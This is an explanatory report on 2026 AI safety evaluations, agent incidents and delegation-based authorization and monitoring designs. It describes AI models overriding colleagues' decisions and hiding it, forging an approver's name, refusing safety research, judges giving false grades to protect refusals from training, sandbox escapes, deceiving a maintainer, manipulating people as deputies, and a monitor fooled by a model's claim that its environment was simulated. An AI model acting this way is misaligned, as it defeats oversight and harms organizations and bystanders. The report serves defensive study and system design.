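Opus 4.5's result of zero disclosures in 20 runs is partly due to how Lynch and colleagues counted. They did not count a run as a disclosure if a person sent the information with the model's help. They had no reliable automated way to score such coaching, because it consists of many messages that each look reasonable. They had also revised the scenario, and Opus 4.5 had disclosed more in earlier versions where the human go-between was more active. Even for direct disclosure, zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true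 rate of up to about 16%. For disclosure through a person, there are only a handful of transcripts and no measured rate.

In one transcript, Opus 4.7 declined to give Jenny its observations for her records, saying "I'd be using you to keep alive a thread I committed to drop." In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro emailed a journalist, then told Jenny to delete their conversation and not admit involvement. In a separate cybersecurity scenario, Gemini made unauthorized changes and forged a manager's name as the approver. The researchers adjusted their scenarios to find failures, so these cases show what can happen but not how often it would happen in a real office.

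Lynch and colleagues could more easily measure whether a model respected a colleague's decision in another scenario, where a project lead overruled the model's objection to an experiment and restricted where the model could post. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. The other eleven models each interfered in 2 to 13 of their 20 runs, but they told the team every time except in one run with Kimi K2.6. Open interference still overrides a decision that wasn't the model's to make, but the team can at least undo it.

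### AISI's simulated research assistants

AISI obtained more reassuring results from a narrower test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Some assignments were ones a model might dislike, such as making AI systems less inclined to preserve themselves. Each gave the model a chance to do deliberately poor work.

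The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An AI grader flagged a few runs, but people reviewed a sample of them and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to do the safety research, sometimes saying that people should approve and oversee such work. Open refusals can inconvenience the researcher, but a person still makes the decision.

When a model worked without a user and declined the task, the software kept sending notices telling it to continue. After two or three notices, the two models that often refused sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and gave in. This is a small sign that repetition can wear down an AI deputy, as it can a human.

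Souly and colleagues tested only for sabotage of safety research. They did not examine whether a model that met a refusal or a technical block would ask somebody else. The absence of sabotage by an early Opus 4.5 in that one setting is therefore compatible with Atlas's behavior and is not a general finding about the model.

### What the risk reports leave out

Developers combine such tests into reports that estimate the chance of a catastrophe. The *Sabotage Risk Report* defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organization to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organization's systems or decisions. It puts the overall risk from Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". It excludes threats that center on people intentionally causing harm.

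The exclusion is a reasonable division of labor, since developers assess deliberate misuse separately. Deceived people remain in scope, because a fooled maintainer does not intend any harm. Cases are harder to classify when a person and a model both contribute. Jenny made a deliberate choice after an AI had spent days giving her reasons, and the matplotlib agent's operator told it to deal with people without asking. An analyst looking only for harmful models and another looking only for harmful people could each leave either case to the other.

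The definition also starts from the access a model already has. Anthropic names eight pathways to disaster, including a model sabotaging research, hiding flaws in code, copying itself to outside systems and manipulating government decisions. A deputy acting for the model could play a part in several of these, and would let the model start with less access than an assessment assumes.

In rare cases, Opus 4.6 sent emails without authorization to finish a task. During internal use, it was aggressive about acquiring authentication tokens, which give access to other systems. When evaluators told it to pursue one narrow goal among other participants, it was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the others. Anthropic attributed the pattern to eagerness to complete assigned tasks and thought it unlikely to contribute to any of its pathways. That reasoning looks weaker after July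 2026, when an agent tried to deceive a real maintainer while pursuing an assigned task.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a separate claim that the company's threat modeling is sufficient. It also lists several ways its evidence could mislead, including harmful behavior that appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find than the company expects. Seeking a deputy could easily be such a behavior, since a model has no reason to do it until something blocks it from acting directly.

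METR compared several companies in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided their most capable internal models, and METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included escaping sandboxes, making up results and gaining extra privileges. A category such as gaining privileges can cover both an agent that exploits a software flaw and one that talks a colleague into helping, but a company would need different defenses against each.

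Some newer tests are more specific. Claude Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews a system card with sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful content to package registries. The section on registries directly tests whether a model will act through an automated system that has already played a part in a real incident. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low.

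### When the grader is also a model

AI systems run and score many of these tests, so the scores also depend on those systems' honesty. Lynch and colleagues gave AI judges 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to maintain a system for monitoring citizens. The judges had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was no.

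One version of the prompt said that developers would use transcripts with that answer to discourage similar behavior in future models. An honest answer would therefore help train future models out of a refusal the judge might approve of. Another version left out this consequence. Each judge answered 90 times per version.

| Judge | Wrong when an honest answer would train refusals away | Wrong when the prompt gave no consequence |
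|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 86% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 22% |

The transcripts were the same, so the stated consequence must have caused most of the difference. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the false answer would train refusals away, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3%. Four models from other developers were wrong between 1% and 14% of the time in the first version. The comparison favors those models because all the transcripts involved refusals by a Claude model on subjects that Claude models tend to care about.

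A model judge that gives a false report is using the training system as its deputy. The judge has no right to decide how a company trains its models, but it influences that decision because the training system acts on its report. Even if the judge's motive is admirable, developers lose the ability to tell what their models are doing, and a judge could protect a bad trait in the same way.

With a stricter definition of following instructions, the Claude judges' error rates fell to between 7% and 23%. Several often declined to answer, which a developer can at least notice, but an explicit option to decline didn't eliminate false answers. Some auditor models that run simulated workplaces also made these errors. When the researchers asked the auditors to grade the runs they had just conducted, Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all 10 and Sonnet 4.6 in 7, while GPT-5.4 made no such errors. A developer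 can reduce this risk by using judges from several companies and having people check a sample of the results.

### Models that notice the test

A propensity test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as it would elsewhere. In AISI's study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36% of cases when it could reason before answering, and the early Opus 4.5 did so in 17%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

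Souly and colleagues made their simulation more realistic by closely imitating the software of Anthropic's coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, the best model could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models still recognized many of the sabotage scenarios as tests, often because the stakes were unusually high. Models may also suspect a test if they meet equally sensitive tasks in real use, so suspicion alone doesn't make the results unrepresentative.

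People are harder to simulate than software. Anthropic acknowledges that messages from simulated humans can read as AI-written, which gives a model good reason to think no real person is involved. This is a particular problem for tests of whether a model will deceive or pressure a colleague, because the clue is in the messages the model is responding to.

Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, and its rate of blackmail in a simulated office rose from 0% to about 7%. The model had apparently been behaving better because it noticed the test. Mythos 5, by contrast, did its most harmful work while calling its surroundings simulated. Developers therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that real behavior will always be worse than the test result.

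Anthropic now looks for awareness of being tested inside the model as well as in what it writes. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that, by this measure, such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that the company says little about which way the choices changed or by how much. The objection is fair because, with so many audits affected, a low rate of misbehavior could mean either that the model has good character or that it is good at recognizing tests, and readers need the size of the effect to tell which.

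### What the audits missed in 2026

The incidents of July 2026 provide a rare check on pre-release testing. Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 behaved roughly comparably to Opus 4.8 in its tests. In exercises Anthropic later built to imitate the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about twice as often as Opus 4.8. The company writes that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

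Anthropic says it had never tested a model on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Its standard tests now include such exercises and two other scenarios, one of which gives the model ordinary programming work that it can finish only by going beyond the limits of its sandbox.

In the programming scenario, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, tried in 70%, so this tendency doesn't simply grow with ability. The other scenario is a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating did so in 38% of runs. The production models' result is encouraging, but this scenario gives one model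 notes left by other agents, whereas in July hundreds of live agents were urging each other on.

New tests like these tend to cover failures that have already happened. They would probably catch another model that behaves like Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise, but would be less likely to catch one that behaves like Atlas, because nobody has yet published a reliable way to count coaching. Searches of old records can also miss incidents. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a test in January 2026, before Anthropic published its risk report on that model. Anthropic's first search for such incidents missed the run, and the company didn't find it until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

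Time also limits what these tests can find. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting its own staff use a model widely as an agent. Mythos Preview's most concerning behavior appeared only later, in monitored internal use. The institute argues that developers should rely less on testing beforehand and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. The maintainer's case supports this, since a 34-hour campaign would not have fit in a one-day review unless the evaluators sped it up.

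Outside evaluators can catch what a developer overlooks, but their tests can also cause real harm. After the incidents, Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The pause reduced the danger to bystanders, but it also excluded evaluators who had just found something Anthropic's own audit had missed. AISI's testing appears to have resumed by November, since the system card for Mythos 5.2 has a section on it.

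## Authorization systems that tie each action to whoever asked for it

Tests before release can miss a model that will look for a deputy, so organizations also need authorization systems that can block its requests when they arrive. Many of these systems check only the last party in a delegation chain, so a deputy's request can succeed even if the system would have refused the same request from the model.

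### Access lists and capabilities

An access list records who may use a resource. When a request arrives, the system identifies the caller and checks whether they are on the list. In a capability system, the request must include an unforgeable reference to one particular resource, which carries the right to use it.

Tyler Close argues in *ACLs don't*, a technical report from HP Labs, that access lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two parties interact, because the messages between them don't preserve the information needed to decide. Suppose Alice and Bob don't trust each other, but both let a report-writing service save files in their folders. Alice asks the service to save a report and gives the name of a file in Bob's folder. The storage system receives the service's request, finds the service on the access list for Bob's folder and overwrites his file. To refuse, it would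 need a record that the request began with Alice, which the message doesn't include.

The service could look up Alice's rights before acting. In the mailing-list thread Miller started, Karp objects that letting a deputy see a requester's permissions can violate an organization's policy or even the law, as with health records. The service would also have to track which actions it takes for Alice and which for itself, such as updating its own log.

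In a capability system, Alice would have to send the service a right to write to Bob's file, and she doesn't have one. The user who overwrote the billing file in Hardy's story would have failed for the same reason.

Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!* applies this reasoning to web browsers. A browser attaches the user's login details to every request it sends to a site, whichever page prompted the request, so a hostile page can trigger actions in the user's name. The essay's remedy is to put an unguessable secret in the address of any page with sensitive buttons, so that a hostile page can't make the request without knowing the secret.

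Capabilities don't prevent every mistake. Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries each of its capabilities until one works can still use the wrong one. They also show that, in the strictest capability systems, rights pass only between parties that are already connected, so an isolated group stays isolated. That guarantee depends on the designer knowing what connections exist. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart, but they exchanged messages through a service for installing packages.

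### How rights shrink along a chain

Several proposals try to restore the missing information by sending a record of the delegation chain with each request. The service at the end then allows an action only if everyone in the chain had the right to it:

$$A = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \cdots \cap R_n$$

Here $R_1$ is the set of actions open to the person who started the task, and each later $R_i$ is the set open to the next party. Their intersection, $A$, contains only the actions that appear in every set. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) treats this intersection as an established rule and as an upper limit on what an agent may do. A valid credential doesn't entitle an agent to take every action in $A$ later, because circumstances may have changed.

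Suppose a user may read invoices and pay up to 500 dollars. The user lets an assistant agent read invoices but not pay them. A finance agent may read invoices and pay up to 10,000 dollars, and the assistant asks it to pay an invoice for 8,000 dollars. If the payment service checks only the finance agent's rights, it makes the payment. Under the intersection rule, the service refuses because reading invoices is the only right that the user, the assistant and the finance agent all share.

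| Request to the finance agent | Check on the finance agent only | Check on the user and the finance agent | Check on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Pay 300 dollars | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Pay 8,000 dollars | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Pay 12,000 dollars | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The 300-dollar payment shows why the check has to include the assistant. The user could have made that payment but chose not to let the assistant make it. When an agent needs broader rights than it received, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends getting a new grant from an independent authority instead of treating the old one as enough.

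Software outside the model has to limit the rights passed on at each handoff, since a misaligned assistant might not limit itself. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding infrastructure calculates each party's rights at every handoff. In a design from *MasDrift* (2026), a model reads the subtask and proposes a policy for the next agent, and ordinary code removes any rights the previous agent didn't have. The next agent might still get more rights than the subtask needs.

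Rights are not always easy to compare. 500 is clearly less than 10,000, but someone has to define whether permission to read one customer's case falls within permission to read all support records. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that each field will need its own definitions.

Rights given to several agents can also add up to more than the user has. If a user with 500 dollars to spend gives five agents a limit of 500 each, they can spend 2,500 together without any agent exceeding its limit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the limits of agents working at the same time add up to no more than what remains of the original budget. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names limits on combined actions as one of two main unsolved problems, along with enforcement while agents are running.

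The intersection rule works for an agent that carries out someone else's task, but not for a person who decides whether to grant a request. An employee who submits an expense claim has no right to pay it, and a contributor who submits a pull request has no right to merge it. A system that applied the rule strictly would refuse every claim and contribution, although accountants and maintainers are there to do what the requester can't. They have to use their own authority, and the result then depends on how well they decide.

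### Signed chains and tokens for one task

Many apps act for users through OAuth, a standard that gives an app a token to use instead of the user's password. OAuth is designed for a person to be present to approve the access. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that agents often act long after that approval and call several services in one task. Without changes to OAuth, developers either let the agent reuse the user's token, which makes its actions look like the user's, or give it a permanent key with broad access.

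On-behalf-of tokens identify the user and the agent separately. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends them because they leave a clear record from the first step. However, they don't limit the rights granted in later steps. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an agent that exchanges one token for another can receive broader rights than an earlier party in the chain had.

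Sweeney (2026), in *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments*, adds that the standard for such exchanges treats its record of earlier parties as "informational only". A flaw revealed in February 2026 also lets a compromised intermediary obtain a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened.

Newer designs are meant to make the whole chain of delegation verifiable. *HDP* (2026) adds each delegation to a single signed record, which a service can check without contacting a central server. *AIP* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind proposal based on macaroons, an older kind of token whose permissions any holder can narrow but nobody can widen. Sweeney instead proposes a server that approves every handoff.

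A token that services can check offline keeps working during an outage, but it may also keep working after the user withdraws permission. A central server can cancel a whole chain of tokens at once, but agents can't use their tokens while the server is down. For high-risk actions, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* favors short-lived grants and online checks.

Sweeney's server would also hold the users' credentials. An agent would present a token for one operation on one resource, and the server would perform the operation and return only the result, so the agent would never have the users' credentials to leak. But the server would itself be a powerful deputy, acting on request with every user's credentials, and a fault in its checks could do more damage than a fault in any one agent's checks.

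### Checks at the moment of action

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call an agent makes, instead of relying on broad permission from the start of the task. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, built such a check, called ScopeGate. It refuses a call unless the operator has approved the tool and any restricted values, such as the destination account. Payments must also stay under a ceiling, and some actions need a key that prevents accidental repeats. No model takes part in the decision or writes the lists of approved tools and values.

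The final version of ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get around it. Those attempts had exposed a fault in an earlier version. In another test, which ran for 40 rounds, a model received the reason for each refusal and tried again. It made 29 unauthorized attempts, all of which failed. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls, but that sample is too small to rule out a wrongful refusal rate as high as 30%.

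ScopeGate, like the policy check that Safin and colleagues tested, works the same way whatever caused the call. Mellafe Zuvic notes that it would refuse the same payment whether the model had read an attacker's text or had a flaw hidden in its weights, although the tests simulated outside attackers.

### What existing frameworks lack

Mellafe Zuvic also examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to build agents. All of them let a developer choose which tools an agent can use, but none checks by default whether the values in a call are authorized. In a demonstration with a mock merchant, LangChain carried out a call that redirected payouts to an unapproved account, while ScopeGate refused the same call.

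These defaults leave much of the decision to the model. In a companion test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic planted instructions that presented an unauthorized action as part of the task. Flagship models attempted the action 19% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the cheaper models that companies are likely to use for high-volume work.

*Delegation Without Trust* compared four systems against eight requirements. Three of them, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, are frameworks for building agents. The fourth is the authorization standard of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools.

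| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Every action traces back to a person's grant | No | Partly |
| Rights can only shrink at each handoff | No | No |
| A stolen token doesn't work elsewhere | No | Partly |
| Tokens expire quickly | No | Yes |
| Keys change automatically | No | Partly |
| Withdrawn rights stop working promptly | No | Partly |
| The system keeps a complete, tamper-evident record | No | No |
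| Software outside the model makes the decision | No | Partly |

The researchers tested only LangGraph. They inspected the code for CrewAI and AutoGen and read the specification for MCP. The three frameworks aren't presented as authorization systems, and developers can add their own checks, so the table describes defaults, not what a careful company would run.

The researchers then built a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each handoff and checks every tool call. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised agent with an ordinary shared credential could take all 8,100 available actions. With the broker, it could take exactly the actions in its task, an average of 1.5. Each check took less than three millionths of a second, so the delay is not a reason to leave the broker out.

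The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. Their simulation defined each task's rights in advance, but a real company would have to work out what each task needs. The broker also depended on identifying the calling agent correctly, and a stolen token still worked if the thief could pass as its owner.

### Progress on standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still deciding how to handle agents. The charter of its OAuth group, *Web Authorization Protocol*, now covers agents that act for users, including across several organizations. On June 1, George Fletcher told the group about 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, an "overwhelming amount", according to the meeting minutes (IETF, 2026).

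Two days later, another IETF group discussed whether to take on the subject. It considered an earlier version of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft whose authors work at companies including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta. The draft applies existing standards to agents and defines no new protocol. Yaron Sheffer strongly supported the work, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026), but thought the document read like a "shopping list of standards" and left its relationship to OAuth unclear.

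Sweeney's own proposal is an individual draft with no official standing. In 2026 the IETF approved a related document on carrying a user's identity between organizations' systems, but Sweeney notes that it doesn't limit what each party may do. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), an August draft, argues that existing mechanisms suit short chains within one organization, while agents increasingly call tools and agents that other organizations run.

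The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how identity standards could apply to agents, and asked for comments by April 2. It received over 600 responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for November. The summary still refers to the work as a planned project.

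### When the identity is real and the reason is false

Even a perfect authorization chain shows only who asked for an action, not whether their stated reason was true. SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026), a commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, describes a hypothetical agent that changes a customer's email address after reading hidden instructions. Every credential is valid and the chain is intact, but nobody wanted the change. Kale proposes attaching a signed summary of the user's request to each call so a tool can compare the request with the action.

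This would work well for a request to change one particular address. But a user who asks an agent to sort out a supplier's complaint hasn't said whether that includes making a payment, so someone has to interpret the request. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that a defender has to infer which inputs led to an action and what goal it serves, because a model doesn't provide that information directly. Their framework specifies what information a perfect check would need, but not how to build one.

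The gap is larger when the assistant persuades a person to make the request. Suppose the finance agent has refused the assistant's request for 8,000 dollars. The assistant emails the user's manager, who is authorized to pay up to 20,000 dollars, and falsely claims that a supplier will stop deliveries tonight unless the company pays. The manager believes this and tells the finance agent to pay. The chain consists of the manager and the finance agent, who are both authorized to pay 8,000 dollars, so the intersection rule allows the payment. Every signature is valid, and the authorization record starts with the manager rather than the assistant.

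The assistant's limits did not carry over because the request left the system as an email and came back as the manager's own instruction. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) calls for audit records that link a user's intent to later delegations and actions, because current records often capture isolated events. A company with such records might be able to connect the email to the payment. Connecting a phone call to the payment would be harder, and in either case the records alone wouldn't show how much the assistant had influenced the manager.

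Outside the organization, there may be no shared chain. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no connection to AISI's systems and could not have looked up what AISI had allowed the agent to do. The agent's invented supporters also had their own accounts, so a signed record of what each account did would have been accurate without revealing that one agent controlled them all.

### Safeguards for decisions people make

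A company can require a second person to approve an action. *Overlaying Governance* includes delegations that take effect only when a set number of people agree. For the manager's payment, the second person could be an accountant, who would check the supplier's contract and payment history instead of relying on the assistant's email.

Limits on irreversible actions reduce the damage when the approvers are wrong. *Bounded Agents* gives each session a budget that an agent can't raise, with separate ceilings on irreversible effects, computing cost and the length of the delegation chain, among other things. Kale recommends splitting sensitive changes into a draft and a separate step that carries it out. A company could also hold large payments for a day, giving someone time to find out that the supplier had made no threat.

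Such limits have to cover people as well as agents. If the assistant persuades the manager to give an instruction that opens a new session with a fresh budget, the assistant has gotten around its own budget.

The system can also ask for confirmation through a separate channel. Under Sweeney's proposal, the server would ask the user for approval directly, not through the agent. The server could state the payee and the amount from its own records, without the agent's explanation. This would stop an agent that claimed an approval nobody had given, but it would not stop the payment in the example, because the manager believes the story and would confirm. To check the story, someone would have to call the supplier on a number the company already had, not one from the email.

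These safeguards take people's time and attention, so a company would do better to reserve them for actions it can't undo and use fixed checks for the rest.

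## What monitoring caught, what it missed and what it would need to see

An authorization check passes any request from someone with the right to make it, so an organization can catch a model that has misled that person only by noticing that something is wrong with the request itself. Monitoring did this unevenly in 2026. AISI ended its runs within an hour of an alert. OpenAI staff saw early signs about eight weeks before the company traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, and Anthropic found its incidents only by searching old records.

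### Why the deputy's log looks normal

When a deputy acts for a model, the log shows a permitted party taking a permitted action. To find evidence of a problem, a monitor has to connect that action to the request that caused it, but different organizations often hold the records of the request and the action.

The attack on the open-source maintainer left traces in several places. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that the agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and sent five file transfers.

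| Record | Who had it | What it contained | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's transcript | AISI | The plan, the fake identities and every step | A reader, while the run was going on |
| Network traffic | AISI | Data leaving by an unusual route | What the agent was using the connection for |
| Accounts and pull request | GitHub | A proposed change and support from other accounts | Who was behind the accounts |
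| Emails and files | The maintainers | Messages from apparent strangers | The fact that one agent had sent them all |

Anyone reading the transcript could have understood the attack quickly, but nobody was reading it. The maintainers had a reason to look closely, but they could judge the change only from the code and the messages.

### How the incidents came to light

| Incident | What led to the discovery | Time until the operator knew |
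|---|---|---|
| AISI's agents on GitHub | An alert about unusual traffic | About three days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | An alert about a different attack, then a comparison of records | Nine days after the breach began |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | A search of old transcripts | Up to about three months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | Gathering transcripts for METR | About seven months |

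At AISI, the unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The alert was only about the use of Tor, and staff discovered the malicious pull request when they began reading what the agent had done. iTnews reports that AISI has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, for similar behavior.

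OpenAI had more warnings and responded to them less effectively. In late May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, two weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, a security tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

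Another alert followed on July 5, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that the agents had a message board or understand why it mattered, and OpenAI resumed testing once it had rebuilt the service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says the company missed or failed to act on these signs. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

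The responders detected the problem but misjudged its importance, though the signs are clearer in hindsight. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which probably made the June alert easier to dismiss. But the responders had already learned that the agents were communicating through a service meant for installing packages, which no hacking exercise required.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the company credited software that combined many small irregularities in its infrastructure records, which other teams might have dismissed as noise. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

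The July 19 alert that finally prompted OpenAI's response came from a separate attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own systems. While investigating, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed on July 20 that it had replaced two of those credentials after the breach. In its own investigation, it had also found the address of OpenAI's package service and the same outside account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they recognized the connection only when they compared records. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder.

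Nobody alerted Anthropic to its incidents. Anthropic began searching on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and the next day found three incidents, the earliest from April. Anthropic could reach two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains part of the delay. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. Sampling can easily miss rare events. The first three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of them. Even a 10% sample would have missed all six more often than not.

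Other organizations have since searched their own records. METR (2026) reports that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

In its first search, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

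The four incidents comprised seven runs. If each run counts as one transcript, the shares are

$$\frac{9.2\text{ million}}{481\text{ million}} \approx 1.9\%, \qquad \frac{7}{9.2\text{ million}} \approx \frac{1}{1.3\text{ million}}.$$

The first stage therefore passed on about one transcript in 52. Of those, about one in 1.3 million belonged to a known incident.

The first figure determines much of the cost. If a model can review a transcript for 10 cents, reviewing 9.2 million would cost $920,000 and reviewing all 481 million would cost about $48 million, which a developer can afford. Closer study is so much more expensive that a developer can afford it for only a very small share of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues' study of the Hugging Face attack used about $300 in computing credits per transcript. Those transcripts were extremely long and the money also paid for experiments, but at that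 price, studying 9.2 million transcripts would cost almost $3 billion.

The second figure determines how much trouble false alarms cause, because with so few real incidents, even an accurate reviewer produces mostly false alarms. The rates below are invented, and the last column assumes that a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm.

| Harmless transcripts wrongly flagged | False alarms among 9.2 million | Hours of human checking |
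|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92,000 | 15,300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,200 | 1,530 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 920 | 153 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 1.5 |

At an error rate of one in 10,000, staff would have to check more than 900 false alarms to find the seven runs that warranted an alarm. They would get used to dismissing alarms, as reviewers get used to approving requests.

Finding all four incidents again is a weak test of what the search could miss. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The first stage also looked only for signs of internet access. An agent that persuaded a colleague through a company's internal chat might leave no such sign, so the result is little evidence of how well the search finds deputies inside an organization.

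### Testing monitors on the recorded incidents

After the incidents, both companies checked whether their monitors would have caught them. OpenAI had monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work, but the Hugging Face attack came from research runs. OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

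A day would have been enough time to stop the attack, but only if someone had decided to. Staff had two weeks after the June 27 alert, and they let the run continue. OpenAI also built its current system knowing what had happened, and the test doesn't show how often the system would page staff about harmless runs.

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its first three incidents. Percentages in the table are shares of the model's actions.

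| Monitor | Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Opus 4.7 and the real company | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New live monitor that blocks actions | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Filters against hacking | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Claude Code's automatic reviewer | 66% blocked | 55% blocked | 7% blocked |
| Later review of reasoning and actions | About 1% flagged | About 50% flagged | Incident flagged |

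The live monitor looks for models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Its perfect record here is encouraging, but Anthropic built it in response to these incidents. It would also need different instructions for a test like AISI's, where the agents were allowed to use the internet but broke the rules in how they treated people there.

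The filters against hacking caught everything because they reacted to the opening instructions, which described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic tested the filters on the models' actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, including many before the model reached the internet. They would have stopped a legitimate exercise just as quickly, which is why evaluators switch them off.

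Claude Code's reviewer is a more realistic option for everyday work. It checks each proposed action and gives the agent a reason for any refusal. In a small number of replays, Opus 4.7 usually abandoned the attack after a refusal, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was refused again. After three refusals in a row, the reviewer passes the decision to the user. The user may then notice the problem, but could also become a deputy for the agent, with all the weaknesses of users who answer permission prompts.

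The reviewer did badly on the internal research model's run. Anthropic thinks this may be because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the reviewer was instructed to allow. Whether an action is acceptable depends on what someone authorized, so a monitor can't reliably judge it without information about the limits of the assignment.

### A monitor that believed the model

The later review missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor accepted the model's claim that the internet was simulated. Publishing a malicious package in a simulation would have harmed nobody, and the monitor classified the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions, up from about 1%.

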